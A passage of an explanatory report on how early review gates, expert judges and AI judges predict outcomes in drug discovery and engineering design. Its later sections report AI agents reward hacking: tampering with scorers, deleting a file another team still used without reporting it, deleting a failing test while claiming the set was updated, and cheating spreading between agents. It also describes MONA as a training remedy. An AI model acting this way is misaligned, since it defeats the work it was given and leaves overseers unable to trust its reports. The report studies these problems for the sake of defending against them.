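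The Phase I success rate may reflect which drugs were selected rather than any benefit from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Jayatunga and colleagues also defined "AI-discovered" broadly, counting vaccines, new molecules, drugs aimed at targets that AI had found, and existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases. A repurposed drug has often been through human safety tests before, so it should pass Phase I more easily whatever the AI contributed.

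The selection objection also weakens the conclusion about targets. In most of the programmes IQVIA examined, AI designed a molecule against a known target, and it chose the target in a smaller share. An average Phase II rate for the whole group is therefore weak evidence of how well AI chooses targets. There is moderately good evidence that AI helps produce well-behaved molecules, but the evidence on targets comes from a handful of programmes, of which rentosertib has gone furthest.

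### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's AI software ranked proteins by their likely role in lung scarring, using data from diseased tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the scientific literature. It put an enzyme called TNIK near the top. Other software then generated molecules to block TNIK. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to naming a candidate. The candidate, later named rentosertib, reduced scarring in animals and appeared safe in the main Phase I trial, which had 78 healthy participants.

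The Phase IIa trial, a small, early form of Phase II, involved 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis at 22 Chinese hospitals. Doctors randomly assigned them to placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with placebo. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity among the rare adverse events. The researchers also measured *forced vital capacity*, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo, according to Insilico Medicine.

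Each group had only about 18 patients, so these averages are imprecise. The paper in *Nature Medicine* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 186 mL for the 60 mg group and −116 to 76 mL for placebo. The true difference, estimated at about 119 mL, could therefore plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 mL. The headline figure also comes from the best of three schedules. If all three had worked equally well, chance alone would make the best one look roughly 35 mL better than it was, just as a top-scoring draft usually turns out worse than its score. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, said the groups were small and larger studies must confirm the result.

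Promising results in this disease have failed to hold up in later trials before. In a Phase II trial of 103 patients, those who took an antibody called pamrevlumab lost lung capacity more slowly over 48 weeks than those on placebo. But *Pamrevlumab for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Raghu et al., 2024) found no significant difference between the drug and placebo in a Phase III trial of 356 patients. Pamrevlumab's Phase II trial was larger and longer than rentosertib's.

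Insilico nevertheless decided to skip Phase IIb, the larger trial that usually comes next, and go straight to Phase III in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported. One argument for this is that patients typically live only two to four years after diagnosis, and another intermediate trial would delay an answer. But if the early signal was mostly luck, the company will find out in its most expensive trial.

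Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enrol 320 patients and compare the drug with placebo over 52 weeks, and announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose. Respiratory Therapy reports that the main measure will be how quickly patients lose forced vital capacity over the year. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives December 2029 as the expected date for first results, with approval possible in September 2030. Chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov said that once there is a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so if approval comes in September 2030, the 18 months of AI-assisted design would be about a seventh of the whole programme.

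So far, the early gates have predicted fairly well that patients would tolerate the drug for 12 weeks. It is still unknown whether the animal results and the AI's ranking of TNIK predicted a lasting benefit.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a pill for plaque psoriasis, is closer to approval than any other drug that could arguably be called AI-discovered. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it and sold it to Takeda. The label is disputed because Nimbus used both machine learning and physics-based simulation, which calculates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. There is no agreed rule for how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count as AI-discovered.

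Zasocitinib's target was a far less risky choice than rentosertib's. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays inflammatory signals. Another TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib (sold as Sotyktu), won FDA approval for psoriasis in 2022, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*. Nimbus started work before that approval, but Takeda already knew that blocking TYK2 helped patients when it had to commit to Phase III.

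Phase II results for the psoriasis drug zasocitinib predicted Phase III results well. *Tyrosine Kinase 2 Inhibition With Zasocitinib (TAK-279) in Psoriasis* (Armstrong et al., 2024) reports that 33 per cent of Phase IIb patients on the highest dose had completely clear skin after 12 weeks. In a Phase III trial of 1,108 people, the figure was about 30 per cent after 16 weeks, according to RTTNews. Psoriasis is a favourable case for early judgement because doctors can see the outcome on the skin within months and later trials measure the same thing as earlier ones.

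A third trial compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports that 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9 per cent on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, who led the trial, credits zasocitinib's greater selectivity for TYK2 and its longer-lasting effect on an inflammatory signal. Both drugs act on TYK2, so the choice of target can't explain the gap. Better molecular design can therefore improve results for patients as well as Phase I results, provided the target is right. The trial can't show how much of the better design came from AI.

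Larger trials also gave a clearer picture of the harms. Takeda describes the drug as generally well tolerated and reports no new safety signals. But in its published figures, 3.0 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had a serious adverse event by week 16, compared with under 1 per cent on placebo. Such events can have many causes, and a Phase I trial with a few dozen volunteers would be unlikely to reveal a difference of two or three percentage points. The FDA is reviewing the drug and should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

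### SGR-2921

Schrödinger's simulation software also helped design zasocitinib. But the company halted development of its own leukaemia drug, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs. The drug was in Phase I. Phase I cancer trials usually enrol patients because the drugs are too toxic to give to healthy volunteers.

SGR-2921 blocks CDC7, an enzyme that dividing cells use to start copying their DNA. CDC7 is an attractive target because leukaemia cells divide quickly, but so do healthy cells in the bone marrow and gut. The laboratory gates gave good reason to think that the molecule would block CDC7 and kill leukaemia cells, but they did not predict whether very sick people could safely take enough of it.

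The deaths might have come from blocking CDC7 or from some other effect of the molecule, and there is too little public evidence to tell which. SGR-2921 would count as a Phase I failure either way, so Phase I success rates can reflect the choice of target as well as the molecule. The division between a phase that tests the molecule and a phase that tests the target is therefore only approximate.

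Santoro describes another kind of failure, in which early signs of benefit do not last. Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, dropped its leading programme in 2025 after this happened. Rentosertib's 52-week Phase III trial is long enough to show whether any early benefit lasts.

### Genetic evidence for the target

Human genetics can provide some evidence about a target before anyone makes a drug. Some people inherit a version of a gene that makes its protein less active, which is like taking a weak drug against that protein all their lives. If they get a disease less often, blocking the protein may help to prevent or treat it. The disease can't have caused the genetic difference, because people inherit their genes before they become ill. A protein that is plentiful in diseased tissue, by contrast, may be plentiful because of the disease.

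For example, people with two copies of a less active variant of the TYK2 gene are less likely to develop psoriasis and several other autoimmune diseases. They also seem more vulnerable to tuberculosis, so the same evidence points to a possible side effect of inhibiting TYK2.

In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) matched past drug programmes with genetic findings that linked the drug's target to the same or a very similar disease. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as those without it. The advantage was larger when researchers were more certain which gene was responsible, and it came mainly from Phases II and III, where the choice of target matters most.

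If a programme without genetic support has a 7 per cent chance of reaching the market, the same ratio gives one with support about an 18 per cent chance. Raising Phase I success from 52 to 75 per cent multiplies the chance of approval by only 1.4. Both estimates are observational, and companies may also run their genetically supported programmes differently. But a reviewer can check the genetic evidence as soon as someone proposes the target, which makes it unusually useful for such an early gate. AstraZeneca also put more weight on the evidence for a target when it revised its project criteria.

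Genetic support is far from a guarantee that a drug will work. Verubecestat had genetic support, because people with a rare variant that reduces amyloid-beta production are less likely to get Alzheimer's disease. But a small reduction over a lifetime apparently does not predict the effect of a large one after the damage has begun. A target without genetic support may still be a good one, because in many genes, harmless variants that change the protein's activity are too rare for researchers to detect their effects.

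### A better test for liver damage

Researchers can also improve the tests a molecule must pass. Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, evaluated a small device in which four types of human liver cell grow in two channels separated by a porous membrane. Fluid flowing through the channels carries the drug to the cells. The researchers exposed 870 chips to 27 drugs whose effects on human livers were already known, and the people who dosed the chips and analysed the results did not know which drug was which.

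The chips flagged 87 per cent of the toxic drugs (their sensitivity) and none of the safe ones (a specificity of 100 per cent). A screening test with those rates would pass every safe drug and 13 per cent of toxic ones. If 10 of every 100 candidates were toxic to the liver, about 1.4 per cent of those that passed would be toxic.

A consortium of drug companies had recommended most of the drugs, so the researchers could not simply pick ones that suited the chip. The list includes seven pairs of chemically similar drugs, one toxic and the other much safer, which can't be told apart by looking for a suspicious structure. It also includes 11 toxic drugs that an older test using clusters of liver cells had missed. All 27 drugs had reached human use or trials, so the toxic ones had already passed earlier checks.

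Twenty-seven drugs are a small sample, and only five to seven of them count as safe, depending on the threshold used. A test that wrongly flagged a quarter of all safe drugs would still have a 13 to 24 per cent chance of clearing all of these, so the true specificity could be well below 100 per cent. Many of the researchers worked for Emulate, which sells the chips. Jack Scannell, whose model of predictive validity appears earlier, was also one of the researchers. The estimate that wider use would be worth more than $3 billion a year to the industry assumes that the chips would do as well on new candidates as they did on well-studied drugs with known effects.

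The test also covers only one organ. It would not have shown that verubecestat does not slow Alzheimer's disease, and nobody has reported whether it would have detected the danger of SGR-2921.

### Surrogate endpoints

Even a late trial may not measure what patients care about. A *surrogate endpoint* is a laboratory measurement or physical sign that researchers use in place of measuring how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. Blood pressure is a useful surrogate because many different drugs that lower it have also prevented strokes. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller, and regulators sometimes approve drugs based on them.

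A surrogate that predicts the outcome well in untreated patients can still mislead when a drug changes the surrogate. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors were already widely prescribing drugs that suppressed the extra beats when researchers set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to find out whether the drugs saved lives.

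*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports a trial that first gave patients the drugs and kept only those whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to stay on encainide or flecainide, or to switch to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had improved the surrogate in every patient, yet the death rate was more than twice as high among those who stayed on them.

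The extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair it. The drugs could also set off fatal rhythms, a risk that counting extra beats could not measure, however carefully it was done. The trial had to count deaths to reveal the problem.

Zasocitinib's trials depend little on surrogates, since clear skin is close to what psoriasis patients want. Rentosertib's trials depend more heavily on a surrogate, vital capacity, which is a reasonable measure because patients with lung scarring who lose it faster tend to die sooner. But a year-long trial with 320 patients is probably too small to show whether the drug helps patients live longer, so later studies would have to test that even if the trial clearly succeeds in 2029.

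## What experts and AI judges can tell from a draft

A reviewer at a gate can decide only some questions from laboratory tests and simulations. The rest depend on the judgment of an experienced person or, increasingly, an AI model. Researchers can check these judgments by asking whether judges agree with one another, whether a new judge agrees with experts, or whether the judgments match what later happened to the designs. Only the last comparison measures predictive validity, and it is the rarest because someone has to carry out the designs, including those the judges disliked.

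A reviewer can still use agreement between judges to estimate how accurate each one could be. If two equally good judges make unrelated errors, the correlation between their scores is the square of each judge's correlation with the outcome. Judges whose scores correlate at 0.24 would then each correlate with the outcome at about 0.49, or less if they share some mistakes. Low agreement therefore usually means that no single opinion is worth much. Judges who agree closely can still be wrong, because people with the same training can make the same mistakes.

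### Chemists choosing compounds

Medicinal chemists often review long lists of molecules to decide which to pursue. Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram (2004) tested how consistently they do this in *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds*. Thirteen chemists each reviewed about 2,000 compounds, including 250 that appeared on every list, and rejected the unsuitable ones. On average, a second chemist rejected only 24 per cent of the compounds the first had rejected, according to the summary in *Estimation of synthetic accessibility score of drug-like molecules*. Two people who each rejected 24 per cent of a list at random would overlap just as much on average, so how poor this agreement is depends on how many compounds the chemists rejected.

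Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, asked 19 chemists to pick promising starting points from about 4,000 small molecules. One chemist accepted 7 per cent of them and another 97 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two chemists' choices was 0.28. When a chemist saw the same molecules again, the similarity to their own earlier choices was only 0.52. At least three-quarters of the group agreed on just 8 per cent of the molecules, and they rejected nearly all of those.

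The chemists also misjudged how they were deciding. On average they said that about eight properties had guided them, but statistical models could reproduce most chemists' choices from one or two. One chemist's choices depended mainly on molecular size, which that chemist had not mentioned. A reviewer can therefore write a sincere rationale for an approval and still leave out the real reason.

Some of this disagreement may be harmless. Several molecules can often become drugs for the same target, and Kutchukian and colleagues suggest that chemists may prefer starting points that suit their own skills. But whether a molecule passes such a gate depends heavily on who reviews it.

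Asking an easier question helps somewhat. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) showed chemists at Novartis two molecules at a time and asked which they preferred. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between chemists was 0.40 and 0.32 in two preliminary rounds, and it was about 0.6 between a chemist's first and second answers to the same question. The team then trained a model on more than 5,000 choices by 35 chemists. Its scores separated approved drugs from molecules that a computer had generated by combining atoms systematically. That is much easier than judging candidates at a real gate, where the ones that will fail also look like drugs.

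In earlier studies that Kutchukian and colleagues review, chemists agreed fairly well on whether a molecule can be made, perhaps because they soon find out when a synthesis fails. But in *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), agreement among experts on the feasibility of key steps in synthesis plans was only 0.23, on another scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Natural products are unusually hard to make, so these experts may have had less relevant experience.

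### Forecasts compared with results

Experts' early ratings of consumer products seem to predict sales less well than ordinary buyers' ratings do. In 2014 Laura Kornish and Karl Ulrich compared ratings of raw product ideas with sales at Quirky, a company that developed household goods from the public's ideas. Consumers' ratings predicted sales better than experts' ratings did, and a panel of 20 consumers was large enough. An idea rated one standard deviation higher sold about 50 per cent faster. However, sales figures exist only for ideas that Quirky chose to develop, and consumers are much better at judging what they would buy than whether a bracket will crack.

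Doctors who run clinical trials have more expertise and more at stake. A 2022 study by Benjamin, Kimmelman and colleagues covered 740 lead investigators who had estimated their own trials' chances of success. The investigators were too optimistic, and their forecasts of the main result were on average no more accurate than answering "50 per cent" every time. They had some ability to tell more promising trials from less promising ones, so a reviewer might use such forecasts to rank projects but ignore the stated probabilities.

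### Carrying out 43 research ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared reviewers' opinions of proposals for language model research with their opinions of the finished work. Human experts wrote some of the proposals, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without seeing any results, and had preferred the AI's.

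Si and colleagues then recruited researchers to carry out the proposals. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random proposal on one of them, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Forty-three people finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ones, after an average of 103 hours' work. Each wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

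| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The average effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and by 0.05 for the human ideas. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. Averaging over 24 ideas cancels out much of the chance error in individual scores, so the early reviewers had probably overrated something the AI proposals had in common.

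The early scores also ranked the ideas poorly, so subtracting two points from every AI idea would not fix them. Early and late scores for effectiveness correlated at 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32, so the proposals that first excited reviewers most tended, if anything, to score lower later. The samples are small, and the 95 per cent interval for effectiveness runs from about −0.25 to 0.54 for AI ideas and from −0.44 to 0.47 for human ones. Early scores could therefore be modestly useful, but a strong correlation is unlikely.

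The written reviews help explain what went wrong. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that the verdict was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Once they had results, reviewers noticed weak comparisons with existing methods, high computing costs and findings that might not generalise. They had almost entirely overlooked these problems at the proposal stage, although a careful reader could have raised some of them. One AI proposal even relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

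The AI also proposed work that sounded impressive but was impractical. One proposal called for native speakers of several languages to rate the results, which an early reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who ran the project used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers cut planned human studies in this way from six AI ideas and no human ones. Excluding those six did not change the main conclusions, so such cuts explain only a small part of the fall.

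These results may not carry over to engineering design. The ideas were about prompting language models, and a chip layout or CAD model contains much more of the finished product than a proposal does. The AI was a 2024 model, and current models may scope their proposals better. The final measure was still reviewers' opinions, although the reviewers had seen results by then. People carrying out AI ideas also spent fewer hours on them than people carrying out human ideas (94 on average, compared with 113), though reviewers rated the two groups about equally on code and on how closely they followed the original plan.

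The study also does not show that the human ideas were better in the end. They scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. It was significant on most measures when Si and colleagues counted every review separately, but several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about whether humans or AI produce better ideas. The evidence that early reviewers overrated the AI ideas is much stronger.

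Having results also seems to help reviewers agree. Li and Chen (2026) note in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that the experts judging the original proposals agreed on only 56 per cent of rankings, where guessing would give 50. Reviewers of complete papers at two machine-learning conferences agreed on 66 and 72 per cent.

### AI models as design judges

Most studies of AI judges compare them with experts and have no outcomes to check against. In *AI Judges in Design* (2026), Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues at MIT and Penn State tested models that can read both pictures and text. Two experts and three trained novices had scored 934 sketches of milk frothers from 1 to 6. The best AI judges received descriptions of nine sketches, each with an expert score, then scored a new sketch from its picture and description. For a second set of 143 sketches of smartphone holders, the experts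 also scored "technical goodness", meaning how well the design suited 3D printing.

Edwards and colleagues compared each AI judge with each expert on nine statistical tests. In most of the tests, the judge passed only if its agreement with the expert was within 20 per cent of the agreement between the two experts. The table gives the average number of tests passed by a judge that used OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025.

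| Quality | Tests passed against Expert 1 | Tests passed against Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness (frothers) | 7.7 of 9 | 7.0 of 9 |
| Drawing quality (frothers) | 4.3 of 9 | 8.7 of 9 |
| Creativity (frothers) | 4.0 of 9 | 7.0 of 9 |
| Usefulness (frothers) | 3.7 of 9 | 1.7 of 9 |
| Technical goodness (phone holders) | 5.0 of 9 | 7.3 of 9 |

The AI agreed with Expert 2 on creativity as well as Expert 1 did, but this is a low standard because the two experts barely agreed. Their kappa was only 0.24, and their scores typically differed by 1.26 points on a six-point scale. For comparison, if an expert's scores were spread evenly from 1 to 6, a judge that answered 3 every time would be off by 1.5 points on average.

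The AI did worst on usefulness, the quality the frother experts agreed on most, partly because better agreement between experts makes the tests harder to pass. But the trained novices also did badly, and Edwards and colleagues suggest that experts judge usefulness by rules of thumb that can't be learned from nine examples. On technical goodness, a third human expert passed all nine tests against both of the other experts. An engineer approving a draft cares most about usefulness and technical goodness, and the AI tended to score both higher than the experts did.

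AI judges can also give noncommittal scores. In *TO-Agents* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored structures generated by topology optimisation. On one set, the AI agreed with the people less than they agreed with one another, but closely enough that it might have served as a fifth reviewer. On a set of cantilevers, which are beams held at one end, it often gave 3 out of 5 to designs that people had rated as poor, so a reviewer who used its scores to discard the worst designs would have kept some of them.

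Newer AI judges do better on a narrower question, how well a design meets a written request. *IndustrialCAD-1400* (2026) is a set of 1,400 written requests for industrial equipment such as pumps and conveyors. GPT-6 Astra looked at three views of each generated assembly and scored from 0 to 100 how well it met the request. Two people who knew the field scored the same views for 80 requests to each of four AI models. The AI's scores differed from the two people's average by about 6 to 7 points, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.92.

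That is strong agreement, but it was relatively easy to achieve because the drafts varied from nearly complete assemblies to ones with major parts missing. A judge can rank those more easily than a set of competent designs. The people and the AI also used the same pictures and scoring guide, so they would miss the same hidden faults, including dimensional errors too small to show in a picture. Measurements of the solid itself don't count towards the benchmark's main score.

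An AI judge may give little weight to the criterion it is asked to apply. *VisionQ* (2026) asked 21 AI judges to compare the outputs of computer-vision methods on a named criterion. The judges agreed with the developers' claims about their methods well above chance, but their choices depended far more on the images than on the criterion. They also changed some answers when the researchers reordered the options. A team can easily check for both problems by swapping the order, which should not change the answer, or the criterion, which should change it if the new criterion favors a different option.

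### Is matching the experts good enough?

If an expert's opinion decides whether a draft moves to the next stage today, using an AI that gives the same ratings should do no harm and costs much less. Edwards and colleagues estimate that an expert paid $200 an hour would charge about $833 to rate 1,000 sketches, while having the expert rate nine and an AI judge rate the rest would cost about $181. The AI also doesn't get tired, and a team could afford to have every draft scored.

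An AI judge might predict outcomes better than the experts it learned from. Suppose a chemist's scores correlate at 0.35 with the outcome and at 0.5 with the same chemist's scores a month later. If an AI learned the chemist's stable preferences without the day-to-day variation, its scores would correlate with the outcome at about 0.5. Training on many chemists could also average out each chemist's quirks.

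An AI judge trained on experts' scores could not average out a mistake that most of the experts make. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study tended to overrate AI proposals, so an AI trained to reproduce their early scores would learn to overrate them too, and its close agreement with the experts would hide the problem. *Exploring Human and Language Model Alignment in Perceived Design Similarity* warns that matching scores can also come from different reasoning. A judge that agrees with experts on familiar sketches for the wrong reasons may disagree with them on a new kind of design.

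Li and Chen tested an AI judge on 26 early research ideas that people had already carried out. For each idea, the judge compared two later versions. One was the version the original researchers went on to test, with its results removed. The other was an untested rewrite that a different AI model had produced in a single attempt. Li and Chen counted a preference only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two versions.

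Overall, the judge preferred the researchers' version in 13 pairs and the untested rewrite in 10. On feasibility, it preferred the rewrite by 16 to 8, although the researchers had shown that theirs was feasible by doing it. With so few pairs, chance could explain that margin, and the rewrites were about a quarter longer, which AI judges tend to like. Letting the judge search the literature didn't solve the problem, and its preference for the researchers' versions on novelty shrank from 19–3 to 13–9. The judge found recent work similar to the researchers' specific claims, but several of the rewrites' claims were too general to match anything, so the judge didn't challenge them.

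An AI judge may also share mistakes with the AI that produced the draft. In *Beyond SMILES* (2026), an expert and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 80 answers to drug-discovery questions. They agreed only slightly, with a kappa of 0.22, and the AI gave the higher score in 46 of their 57 disagreements. A second Claude model rescored 40 of the answers and agreed much more closely with the first, with a kappa of 0.78, but that agreement was not a good reason to trust the scores.

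The answers in that study do not show which mistakes the judge and the generator shared. But two models with similar training could easily share a false belief, such as that a dataset exists or that an alloy can bear a certain load. The generator would then put the error in the draft, and the judge would approve it. Using a judge from a different developer, as *IndustrialCAD-1400* did, probably reduces the overlap but can't eliminate it, because developers train on much of the same public text. The problem gets worse if someone trains the generator to get the judge's approval.

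An AI judge that matches experts is good enough to screen many drafts when mistakes have minor consequences and someone will soon test the drafts it selects. Agreement with experts doesn't justify relying on the AI for an expensive or irreversible approval, and the experts themselves may not be reliable enough for that decision.

### When reviewers see an AI's recommendation

Many teams will keep a person in charge and show them the AI's opinion, but the person's judgement is then no longer independent. In 2024 Jacqueline Lane, Léonard Boussioux and colleagues tested this arrangement with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for early-stage social ventures. They had 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screen 48 proposals. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and some also saw its reasons.

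Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. On criteria that called for personal judgement, they followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons than when it gave only a verdict. Experts were affected as much as other screeners. We can't tell from the experiment whether the extra rejections were right, because nobody yet knew how the ventures would turn out. But explanations can make people more likely to follow an AI, though one might hope they would help people spot its mistakes.

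Medical images have known answers, so researchers can tell when deferring to AI does harm. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI system's suggestion. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 45 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

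Design reviewers may be more or less suggestible than radiologists, but even a moderate effect from seeing the AI's verdict would matter. Suppose an AI judge has wrongly approved 100 faulty drafts, and an engineer working alone would catch 80 of them. If the engineer catches only 45 after seeing the approvals, 55 faulty drafts get through instead of 20. Asking engineers to record their own verdict before they see the AI's would prevent most of these extra misses, but it would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

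## When the AI is optimised to win approval

The judges and scoring methods described so far mostly assessed drafts that nobody had optimised for high scores. This will probably change, because an obvious way to improve a drafting AI is to train it on the scores its drafts receive. The AI may then learn *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used to judge or train it without doing what people wanted.

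### Why a useful score can stop working

Choosing the highest-scoring of many existing drafts does not change how well the score predicts the outcome. The chosen draft's score is inflated (the optimizer's curse), but under the normal model, choosing from more drafts never lowers its expected outcome. Training an AI to raise the score, however, changes which drafts exist, so the correlation engineers measured on the old drafts may not hold for the new ones.

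Suppose a stress simulation divides a bracket into fairly large pieces, which blur the high stress at a sharp inside corner. Human designers round such corners by habit, so the simulation's scores for their brackets have a correlation of 0.9 with strength in a load test. An optimiser then earns points for low calculated stress and low weight. Removing the rounding saves a little metal and hardly changes the calculated stress, so the optimiser removes it from every bracket. Its brackets score better than the human ones but crack sooner. Shrinking the scores towards the average, the remedy for the optimizer's curse, would not fix the forecasts, because the amount of shrinkage is based on the correlation for human designs, which does not hold for the optimiser's.

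Searching hard for a high score can also lead to designs unlike any that engineers used to check the score. This is why the chip placer PPAPlace eventually made one circuit's true timing worse.

A search can exploit errors in physical measurements too. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an automated search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program connected transistors through programmable switches, measured the output of each real circuit and kept the ones that scored best. One successful circuit instead worked as a radio receiver, picking up a signal from nearby computers and passing it on. A signal at the output is good evidence of an oscillator among circuits that engineers would normally draw, but the test did not check where the signal came from.

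### How often current agents cheat

Unlike the 2002 program, which had no information about its test, agents built on language models can read a test, edit the files it depends on and write a misleading report of their work. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

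In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable cheating rates for different models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker covers 20 models on 25 scenarios made up of ordinary tasks, and gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. The table gives eight of the results. Those for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

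| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Faisal reports that in one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An agent told to shrink a chip could similarly remove a circuit that another team needs.

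The best models rarely cheat, but a design project gives an agent many opportunities. If GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 per cent carried over to chip design, an agent that completed 200 independent tasks would have an 80 per cent chance of cheating at least once. The rate in chip design could be higher or lower, since Gray Swan's scenarios are general tasks. The choice of model also matters, because the worst models cheat nearly 80 times as often as the best.

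Agents also misreport their work in actual use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstated success in about 2 per cent. One agent was asked to update a set of tests, deleted one it couldn't get to work, and then reported that it had updated the whole set.

Cheating can spread when several agents share their work, as they do in many new chip-design systems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. A team that rejects a draft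 for cheating should therefore keep it out of the record that other agents read.

### Rewarding results, steps or foresight

Whether an agent learns to cheat across several design stages depends partly on how its developers reward it during training. With *outcome supervision*, they reward the agent for the final result, such as a chip's timing after routing. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat every earlier decision that tended to raise the reward, whether or not it improved the chip.

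With *step-by-step supervision*, also called process supervision, an overseer also scores each step. This gives the agent more feedback and discourages steps that look bad. But ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over the whole sequence, so an early step still gets credit for raising later scores. An agent can therefore earn the most reward by taking steps that look good to the overseer and also make high scores easier to get later.

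Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose removing that credit with a method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The overseer predicts how useful a step will be for the rest of the project, without seeing what follows from it, and the agent receives this prediction, called *foresight approval*, as a reward. Training treats each step separately and ignores all later rewards.

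Let *r*ᵢ be the immediate reward at step *i* and *A*ᵢ the overseer's approval of that step. When the agent acts at step *i*, the two methods train it to maximise the expected value of different sums:

ordinary reinforcement learning: *r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + … up to the last step

MONA: *r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

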